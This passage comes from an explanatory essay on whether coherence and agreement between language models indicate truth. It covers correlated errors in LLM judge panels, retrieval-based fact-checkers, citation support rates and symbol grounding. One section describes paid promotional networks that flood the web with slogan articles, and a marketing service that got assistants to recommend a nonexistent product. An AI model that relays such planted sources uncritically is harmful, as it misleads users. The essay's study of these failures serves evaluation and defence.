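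The witnesses also both keep quiet 50 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 25 per cent when it is false, so their silence would make Robert's guilt more likely. Huemer noticed that his assumptions always have this consequence, and he avoided it by redefining what it means for a report to have no credibility of its own. On the new definition, one witness's assertion has no effect unless the other backs it up. The assumptions are then consistent, and silence no longer counts in favour of the claim.

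But under the new definition, a single report is still evidence. Someone who has heard one witness but not the other must average over two possibilities. The probability rises if the second witness agrees and stays the same if not, so the average is above the starting point. That increase gives the first report the slight credibility, as ordinarily defined, that Lewis asked for. Huemer's argument does show that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, although he still finds the theory implausible.

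Other defences also depend on definitions. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim's probability at 50 per cent. A report that raised it from 10 per cent to 50 would have a ratio of 9, which is far from worthless. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2014) shows that the negative results do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If two people both mention, unprompted, that the thief carried a yellow umbrella, it is hard to believe that they made it up separately. Ted Poston argues that BonJour's position fails only within the probabilistic framework and that Thagard's theory escapes the proof, though Thagard's theory already gives observation reports some credibility of their own.

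### When the more coherent story is less likely

Even if coherence can't create support, it might help people choose between stories. But no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be right, even when the two groups of witnesses are equally reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, as did Olsson in 2005.

Both results assume that a measure of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. One such measure is $P(A\wedge B)/P(A\vee B)$, the overlap between two claims, which is 1 when they coincide. Another, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, is $P(A\wedge B)/(P(A)P(B))$, which is higher when witnesses agree on something specific. The theorems also assume conditional independence and individual credibility. A review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes individual credibility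 as a better than chance probability of reporting accurately. Finally, other things must be equal. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that the whole story is true, while Olsson holds fixed the initial probability that a witness is reliable and lets the story's prior probability vary.

A small example shows how the proof by Bovens and Hartmann works. Three witnesses each report one claim, and every report has a likelihood ratio of $\lambda$. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the three claims are false. Then the probability that the whole story is true, given the reports, is

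$$\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1/\lambda+a_2/\lambda^2+a_3/\lambda^3}.$$

Both stories in the table have a prior probability of 10 per cent:

| Prior probabilities | Story true, ratio 2 | Story true, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Story 1: all true 10%, one false 20%, all false 70% | 35% | 83% |
| Story 2: all true 10%, two false 90% | 31% | 92% |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single mistake, which is possible only in Story 1. Weak witnesses often make two, which lowers the probability of Story 2 more. So whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent is less likely to be true at one of these two levels of reliability. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who agree completely. For any measure that doesn't give all such cases the same score, he finds a probability of reliability at which the case it ranks as more coherent is less likely to be true. He concludes that if a connection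 with truth is essential to coherence, there is no such thing as coherence.

Huemer rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on content. Two witnesses who each say something once provide more support than one witness who says it twice, although the content is the same. He also thinks that "other things equal" should include the prior probability of each separate claim. The claims in Story 1 have an average prior of 23 per cent, and those in Story 2 have an average of 40 per cent. If these priors also had to match, no reversal could occur with three equally reliable witnesses. But according to the Stanford entry, philosophers who keep adding conditions may end up making coherence a guide to truth by definition.

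Some philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of statements is the more probable one in most cases. Incoherence is also still a good reason to recheck the statements. The theorems rule out a score that anyone could work out from a story without knowing how reliable its sources are. That matters for long chatbot answers, whose parts nearly always fit together and usually come from one source.

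### Two checkers that accept the same false claim

It is doubtful that two language models are conditionally independent witnesses, because they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. They use the term "false agreement" for cases where both models accept a false claim.

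Take only claims that are false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that each checker wrongly accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The definition of covariance then gives the share that both accept:

$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the false agreement that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlated errors. Their sum can never exceed the error rate of the better checker. If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, the first term is 0.5 per cent and the square root is 0.0654. The table shows what happens as the correlation rises. It assumes that both checkers accept every true claim, which keeps the likelihood ratios simple.

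| Correlation | False claims both accept | Likelihood ratio when both accept | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 45 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 35 | 43% |
| 0.69, the maximum | 5% | 20 | 0% |

The better checker alone has a ratio of 20. At the maximum correlation, the other checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so its agreement adds nothing, like a copied report.

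Correlation between checkers' errors increases false agreement by a larger factor when the checkers are more accurate. If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims, a correlation of 0.26 roughly doubles the share that both accept, from 4 per cent to 8.2 per cent. If each accepts 1 per cent, the same correlation multiplies that share by about 27, from 0.01 per cent to 0.27 per cent. As models improve, false agreement should become rarer, but a growing share of it will come from mistakes the models have in common.

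### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

The formula requires error rates, which nobody can calculate without knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself and must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and anyone can tell this without knowing which number is larger.

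Two models may also both accept the false claim ("larger") and reject the true one ("smaller"). Each model is consistent and the two agree, but both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim, so the test finds six shared errors and misses the other four.

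No other way of counting the verdicts would find the other four without further assumptions. If we swap the labels "true" and "false" within a pair, a shared flip becomes agreement on the truth, but every verdict stays the same. The test therefore runs into Keller and Marsh's problem, in which two opposite sets of answers are equally coherent and we can't tell from the answers alone which set is right.

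The experiments tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets, including simple factual statements, common misconceptions and questions about short passages. The researchers read each model's verdict from its probability of answering "Yes" and from probes on its activations. The models had a strong tendency to say yes, and their raw outputs jointly accepted 30.2 per cent of false claims. Adjusting the outputs to say yes as often as the probes did reduced this to 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for one type of probe. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. The part of joint acceptance expected by chance fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlated part fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent.

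On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims accepted by both outputs in a typical corrected pair were false. The test for contradictions could certify only 2 to 11 per cent. It caught 71 to 98 per cent of shared errors in the raw outputs, mainly because a model that accepts nearly every claim often contradicts itself. In the corrected outputs it caught 30 to 78 per cent. The test would find even fewer contradictions in a model trained to be consistent, whatever the model's accuracy.

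People often recommend choosing a checker from a different model family. With one type of probe, doing so reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. This is partly because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Without them, the benefit was still at most about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing which families the models belong to.

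Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that two models had accepted. The classifier did no better with both models' activations than with one model's. An ordinary truth probe outperformed both versions, so using a more accurate checker helped more than adding a second model. These models gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and they judged claims from fixed datasets. Errors may be more correlated when a model judges text that another model wrote.

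### Panels of judges and majority votes

The same correlation affects larger panels. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Guneet Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A correlation of 0.44 between each pair would produce this result, because averaging nine such judges reduces random error only as much as averaging two independent ones.

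Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent. The models averaged about 75 per cent, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority roughly 98 per cent of the time. The vote fell short because the models made the same mistakes. On average, 87 per cent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Only one of the 15 correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers think came after the models' training data.

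Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help seems too strong. The vote beat the average model by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, and someone without an answer key may not know which model is best. They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

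In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) examined panels of models that decide whether to accept a factual claim without looking anything up. They took true claims, altered a number or a name in some of them, and had three small models judge the results. The judges' errors on altered claims had an average correlation of 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. Among alterations that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9 per cent of the false numbers and 3.1 per cent of the false names. These rates were 3.13 and 18.13 times what independent errors would produce. The multiple was larger for names even though shared errors were rarer, as one would expect when error rates are low.

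Their figures also give the likelihood ratio of a vote, the quantity that mattered for Lewis's witnesses:

| Alteration and rule | True claims accepted | Altered claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, majority | 58.1% | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Number, unanimous | 27.3% | 20.1% | 1.4 |
| Name, majority | 63.9% | 11.9% | 5.4 |
| Name, unanimous | 39.4% | 3.5% | 11.3 |

If a claim about a number starts with a 50 per cent probability of being true, a vote in favour raises that only to 58 per cent, whether or not the vote is unanimous. For claims about names, unanimity roughly doubles the strength of the evidence. A system that seeks outside help only when the three judges disagree would miss any altered claim they all accept.

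Panels of larger models also unanimously accepted false claims. Of 190 scientific claims that published research contradicts, a panel of small models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel with up to 72 billion parameters per model accepted 21. When Zhou and Lin gave the small panel a trusted reference for each claim, it did not unanimously accept any false claims of the three kinds tested. The references for claims with altered numbers and names directly contradicted the alterations, so in those cases the judges mostly had to compare two sentences.

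### Why panels do better at mathematics

Agreement between different models can be very informative on reasoning problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem independently, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by one of the four. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this picked a correct solution 17 times, the most possible with those candidates, compared with 11 times when choosing the most common answer among the 12. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

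Liu's results look better than those on Colombian law partly because the studies compare panels with different baselines. Liu mostly compares a panel with repeated samples from one model. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. A panel therefore has an advantage over resampling, even though its members' errors are far from independent. Manrique and colleagues compare a panel with its best member, and their panel includes some weak models. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

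The kind of answer matters at least as much. Two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim have necessarily given the same wrong verdict. Two models that both fail a problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 will often give different numbers. Liu's model of a panel separates these effects. For $M$ models with average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, the probability that all of them agree on one wrong answer is

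$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1,$$

where $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that attracts the others. The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong. For four models that are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.47, it is 11.4 per cent, compared with 0.8 if their errors were independent. If $s$ is 0.3, all four give the same wrong answer on only 0.09 per cent of problems. If $s$ is 0.9, they do so on 7.5 per cent, and for true-or-false claims, where $s$ is 1, on the full 11.4. Models can thus fail on the same problems and still be useful to one another, provided that they fail in different ways.

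Liu's measurements mostly fit this pattern. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3.0 per cent of the graduate science questions and 14.3 per cent of a broad set of ten-option questions. When the science answers were unanimous and wrong, the models had usually applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. A unanimous answer was right 99.5 per cent of the time on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems but only 76.9 per cent of the time on the science questions, even though unanimity is the strictest agreement one can require.

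The solution to a mathematics problem also follows from the problem itself, so each model can work it out by its own route and make its own mistakes along the way. Nobody can work out who the mayor is. If four models all finished training before Keller left office, their agreement on "Keller" is worth no more than one model's checks on itself, and a fifth model trained on text from the same period would add nothing. (Groups of agents that keep talking to one another may even return to an error after someone has corrected it.)

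## Checking claims against documents

The town's website may have listed Keller's successor the day after the change of mayor. A program that reads the website gets information that a model trained earlier doesn't have. In the usual arrangement, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and adds them to the text that the model continues. The same arrangement can produce an answer with citations or check an existing answer.

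### One wrong answer, step by step

A typical checker splits an answer into claims, searches for documents, selects passages from them, judges whether each passage supports the claim, and combines the verdicts. Suppose a chatbot says that the toy model in Karpowicz's paper gives "fox" a probability of 47.3 per cent and "dog" 14.5 per cent. The figure for "dog" is right, but the paper gives 31.6 per cent for "fox". The 47.3 per cent also comes from the paper, where it is the probability that one of the model's components would assign to "fox" if it acted alone.

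The splitter has to write claims that make sense on their own. If it drops the reference to the paper, it produces "'fox' has a probability of 47.3 per cent", which doesn't refer to any particular document and which a search is unlikely to settle. Suppose the splitter avoids this error of lost context and produces two claims, both about what the paper reports.

The search can then return nothing, the wrong document or an old version of the right one. A model that decides when to search may also not search at all. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models. Gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3 per cent of its requests, and the answers it gave without searching still averaged more than 1,300 characters. In the "fox" case, the search finds the current version of the paper.

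The paper is long, so the checker cuts it into passages and ranks them by similarity to the claim. The top passage lists what each component would predict alone. It contains both "fox" and 0.473, so it outranks the passage with the final figure of 31.6 per cent. Choosing this passage is an error because it misleads without the text around it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how often this happens in research systems, where several model-driven programs search, take notes and write a report. They found that the full documents did not support 3.8 per cent of the extracted snippets in one system and 6.4 per cent in another.

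The judge, usually a language model, now receives the claim and the passage. It matches the word and the number but does not account for the number belonging to a single component, so it returns "supported". This is an inference error, though a judge with the whole page would have been less likely to make it.

The last error depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Many checkers pass a claim if any passage supports it. The passage with 31.6 per cent may also have reached the judge and contradicted the claim, but that has no effect under this rule, so both claims pass and the answer scores two out of two. Rejecting any claim that a passage contradicts would have caught this error, but it would also reject true claims whenever the search turned up a page that wrongly contradicted them.

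### Which step fails most often

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write news stories with false elements. They extracted 697 claims by hand and had GPT-4o judge each one, once from memory and once with up to five Google results. They then checked its verdicts themselves.

| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 50% | 71% |
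| Wrong verdict | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

Search made the checker more useful but less trustworthy, because the share of its verdicts that were wrong rose from 9 to 16 per cent. The researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to empty results and 27 to bad reasoning, so in about 70 per cent of the errors the search had returned nothing useful.

The average combines a gain on false claims, where right verdicts rose from 39 to 72 per cent, with a loss on true claims, where they fell from 87 to 68 per cent. One likely reason for the loss is that GPT-4o treated a lack of confirmation as evidence against a claim. The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but the model still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Most of these verdicts were right, but three-quarters of all the claims in the experiment were false, so guessing "false" would usually be right.

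Models judge claims more accurately when someone supplies the right document. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, gave two small models 300 claims about entries in DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. From memory, the models judged 71.7 and 74.7 per cent of the claims correctly. With the database entries for the people and places in each claim, they reached 84.3 and 84.0 per cent. Part of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers requested only when they supplied the entries. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, had models check similar database facts against a collection of more than two million web documents. The evidence helped in some settings but not in others, which is consistent with search being the weak step.

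### When a program can compute support

If every step works, a pass certifies that the documents support the claim. Karpowicz defines this kind of support exactly. Let $K(r)$ be the set of claims in a response $r$, and let $E$ be a body of evidence that somebody has authorised without consulting the true answer. Let $E^*$ be everything that follows from $E$ by the permitted steps of reasoning. The response is grounded in $E$ when

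$$K(r) \subseteq E^*.$$

The true answer appears nowhere in this definition. A program can therefore certify support in cases where it has no way to certify truth.

A program can check whether documents support a response if the response contains a finite number of claims and the program can determine whether any given claim belongs to $E^*$, the set of statements that follow from the documents by the permitted steps. It then tests the claims one at a time. A table of election results meets the second condition if the only permitted step is adding up votes. The condition fails if all the rules of first-order logic are permitted, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a statement follows from others. Nobody has a complete list of the permitted steps for ordinary prose, so practical checkers ask a language model to estimate whether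 the documents support each claim.

Karpowicz proves that support and truth are independent by constructing two cases. In the first, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra", but its documents cover only the country's population and largest cities, so the answer is true but unsupported. In the second, a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this for the summit of Everest gives a supported but false answer, because water boils there at about 70°C.

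A claim entailed by a source is guaranteed to be true only if the source is true. A claim that restates a false source is also false, but one that says less than the source may still be true. For example, a page that gives the wrong date for Keller's election still correctly implies that Keller was elected.

The framework also assumes that adding evidence never removes a conclusion. Karpowicz acknowledges that not all reasoning works this way, and reasoning from documents clearly does not. A retraction notice should remove support from every claim that depended on the retracted paper, but under this assumption those claims remain in $E^*$.

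Shami and colleagues call checks within a database tests of coherence and checks against outside documents tests of correspondence. The second label is too strong, because a web page is itself a set of claims. Agreement with the page shows only that a claim coheres with a larger set of claims, unless the claim is about the page itself, as in the "fox" case.

### Verified, refuted and undecided

A checker with only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported", can't distinguish refuted claims from those the evidence leaves undecided. An editor should correct a refuted claim, but look further into an undecided one or tell the reader it is unconfirmed. FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, made a three-way division standard in fact-checking research, with the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

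A judge given a single question with three permitted answers can still default to whichever is easiest. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) instead use separate prompts to ask the judge whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The judge answers each prompt several times, and the majority answer is used. The table shows how often three large models produced each of the four possible results on 400 short factual answers, half of them wrong.

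| Can it verify? | Can it refute? | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Verified | 23% |
| No | Yes | Refuted | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | 31% |
| No | No | Undecided | 11% |

The models labelled 54 per cent of the answers as verified, then labelled well over half of those same answers as refuted. Asking the models only for verification would not have revealed this contradiction.

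The judges' F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.736 on the claims with a clear result, compared with 0.657 for a single true-or-false question asked about every claim. The comparison favours the two-question method, which gave a clear result on only 58 per cent of claims, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard ones. The two questions also cost about twice as much.

These judges worked from memory, so a contradictory result revealed a conflict in the model. If a judge works from documents, the same result could reveal a conflict between passages. Had the judge of the "fox" claim seen both passages, it might have verified the claim from one and refuted it from the other, which would have given someone a reason to check the paper.

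### How often citations support their claims

A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research a set of questions and write reports with citations. A program opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Four of the results were:

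| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so the last column doesn't mean that half of what GPT-5.4 wrote was false. A three-way verdict would have separated the contradicted claims from the others.

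More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine. Their scoring rule may contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A writer who cites a source only for the last sentence of a paragraph would lose marks for the others.

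*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Onweller's team took some of its questions from that benchmark but got much lower figures, using different models and a different test. Scoring rules strongly affect such percentages, so comparing two of them requires knowing how the researchers defined a failure.

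Hirsch's team looked for where errors arise in three research systems. Programs that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, a program that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0 per cent. The program that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7 per cent of the report's errors. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31 per cent were statements with no basis in the program's notes. Giving this program the original snippets instead of notes and telling it to avoid uncited information raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

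Evidence for a claim may exist even when the attached citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims unsupported by their attached citation were supported by another page cited in the same answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited.

### How far to trust the checker and its human labels

Google often shows an AI Overview, a short generated answer with links, above the ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Half of the statements had a citation that an automatic checker could test, and the checker found support for 47.1 per cent of those statements. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none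 of the cited pages contained.

The researchers also labelled 100 statements by hand, and their labels show how to correct the figure. People found support for 67 statements. The checker passed 51 of those and wrongly passed 3 of the other 33. Its pass rate is therefore $s = 51/67 = 0.761$ for supported statements and $f = 3/33 = 0.091$ for unsupported ones. If $q$ is the true share with support, the checker passes a share of $sq + f(1-q)$, so

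$$q = \frac{0.471 - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.380}{0.670} = 0.567.$$

Agnoli and colleagues report a corrected estimate of 56.7 per cent, based on only 100 labels, with a 95 per cent interval from 45.3 to 68.6. By the same figures, about 92 per cent of the statements that the checker passed had support, but so did about 26 per cent of those it failed.

The checker agreed with people on 81 of the 100 statements. Two judges who handed out labels at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 51. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this chance agreement:

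$$\kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.61.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and people don't reach it either. Hirsch's team trained graduate students and had them practise before they classified citation errors in 50 sentences. Pairs of students agreed with a kappa of 0.71, and a third person settled their disagreements. The automatic method matched the settled labels on 76 per cent of sentences. On a different task, grading medical answers, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. When a checker disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong, so a checker with a measured accuracy of 80 per cent could be somewhat more accurate than that.

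Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better against physicians' criteria than the rest, and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them. The model may have answered from its weights and found the links afterwards. But the criteria mostly measured whether an answer contained what physicians expected, and 89 per cent of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, so the result doesn't rule out that supported statements are more likely to be true than unsupported ones.

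### How sources fail

Reputable sources contain errors, such as the false claim that remained for 40 years in a published proof about finite simple groups. A checker that compared an answer with that proof would have accepted the claim.

Sources also go out of date, often without any visible change. In a 2020 study, Jodi Schneider and colleagues examined how later papers cited a clinical trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of 112 papers whose citations they could read, 107 did not mention the retraction. Anyone who checked a claim about the treatment against one of those 107 papers would have found support for it in a recent, respectable publication.

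Many pages that make the same claim may come from one source. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a Chinese business that publishes promotional articles so that chatbots will find them. They asked Baidu's assistant to rank makers of road bikes, and in two of three attempts it used the slogan "one king and four queens" to describe the brands. The "king" was a client of the business. Of the 98 pages behind the answers, 51 had the client's brand or the slogan in their titles, and on one platform 107 accounts had used the slogan in 254 titles. A checker that counted pages would have found widespread agreement, although copies of one report add no evidence for it.

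The network has 1,985 accounts and about 466,000 articles that the researchers classify as paid promotion. Between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the pages that nine assistants cited came from it. The low figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the high one includes any page that names the client, even honest coverage. The researchers chose questions whose answers the network was trying to influence, so neither figure applies to ordinary questions.

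Some planted claims are entirely false. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed how, in a few days, a marketing service got major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best of its kind.

Machine-written text is also now common among cited sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16 per cent of the sources they cited as AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, and the software can make mistakes. But a model may have written the page from its weights alone, in which case checking another model's claim against it is close to asking a second model. The two models may share errors, even though the check appears to use an outside source.

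### Where a chain of reports ends

People depend on reports almost as heavily as language models do. Few readers have seen any evidence about the death of Elizabeth I, and most know their own date of birth only because someone told them. Philosophers call such reports testimony and disagree about what entitles anyone to believe them.

David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, testimony is evidence like any other, and its weight depends on how reliable that kind of witness has been. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are born with a tendency to believe what others tell them and to tell the truth themselves. He argued that if trust came from experience, children would be the most sceptical, but they are the most trusting. In 1992 C. A. J. Coady added that nobody has personally compared enough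 reports with the facts to support Hume's generalisation. Most of what we count as experience of reliable witnesses is something others have told us.

Reid's default trust makes sense where most speakers know what they are talking about and have little reason to lie. It works poorly for web pages about road bikes, because many of the writers are paid to praise one brand. For such pages, Hume's demand for a track record seems right, even if no one can meet it for every source.

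John Hardwig's 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence" describes a physics article with 99 authors, some of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it, so no single author had all the evidence. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group. He also thought it was often rational to defer to an expert, since a layperson who insists on judging the evidence themselves will usually judge it worse. That is a good reason to accept some claims from documents without repeating the work behind them, provided that somebody did that work.

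The reports of Elizabeth's death lead back to a witness. John Manningham, a law student, recorded her death in his diary in March 1603 and noted that her chaplain, Henry Parry, had told him of being present. A textbook that relies on the diary is a few steps from Parry, who saw the event. Each later report depended on an earlier one, so if the queen had recovered, Manningham would have written something else. The slogan about the bikes also has a long chain of reports behind it, but the articles would have praised the same brand whether or not its bikes were any good.

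The people who relay a report don't all have to believe it. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons teaches it accurately, and the pupils can learn from the lessons. A language model could relay an observation in the same way, whether or not it has beliefs, as long as its answer depends on the report. A program can even make the first report, such as an hourly river gauge reading. Citations help a reader follow the chain of reports only if the cited page indicates how its author found out.

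In the mayor example, a news story might cite the council's minutes, which might record that the clerk watched the successor take the oath. A reader who follows the sources back that far reaches the clerk's observation, which establishes who took office that day, but the successor may have resigned since.

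## What connects a model's words to things in the world

A claim needs reference, the link between a word and a thing, before any evidence can count for or against it. The clerk's minutes establish who took the oath only because the name in them belongs to a particular person. The claim about the tank depends on a similar link. If the town had a second tank beside the quarry, and "the tank on the hill" didn't pick out one of the two, no water level would make the claim true or false, and nobody could say which gauge to read.

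People in the town can point at the tank, but a model trained only on text has never seen one, and researchers disagree about whether its words refer to anything. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the sceptical view that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The sceptical view draws heavily on Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which criticises the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. An observer can interpret such symbols as being about horses or tanks, but Harnad asked how they could be about anything without an observer.

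In Harnad's main example, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. He thought learning this way would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. People have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, using their own language and their knowledge of what sorts of things people write about. In Harnad's second version, the learner has no first language and no source of information except the dictionary. He thought this version was impossible, and closer to the situation of a program that only manipulates symbols.

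Later researchers studied the same problem with graph theory. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and looks for the smallest set a learner must already know to learn the rest from definitions. For example, a dictionary might define "big" as "large", "large" as "big", "rock" as "stone", "stone" as "rock" and "boulder" as "large rock". Someone who knows "big" and "rock" can learn the other three words. Knowing only "big" isn't enough, because "rock" and "stone" are defined only by each other. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) suggests that people probably learn the starting words through their senses.

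That was also Harnad's solution. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the mind keeps a copy, which is enough to tell two horses apart. To recognise something as a horse, the mind has to keep only the features that distinguish horses from similar animals, such as mules and donkeys. The word "horse" attaches to this filtered representation, and a learner who also knows "stripes" can then learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes". Harnad thought neural networks might do the filtering. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this ties a word to a sensory representation, which is also inside the system. They say we still need to explain what makes that representation about horses.

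### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation $M$ that pairs each expression $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ that people can use it to convey, and understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn $M$.

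In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

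O handles small talk well because its replies only have to sound like B. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and can't build anything from the instructions, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because A reads meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and bears. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

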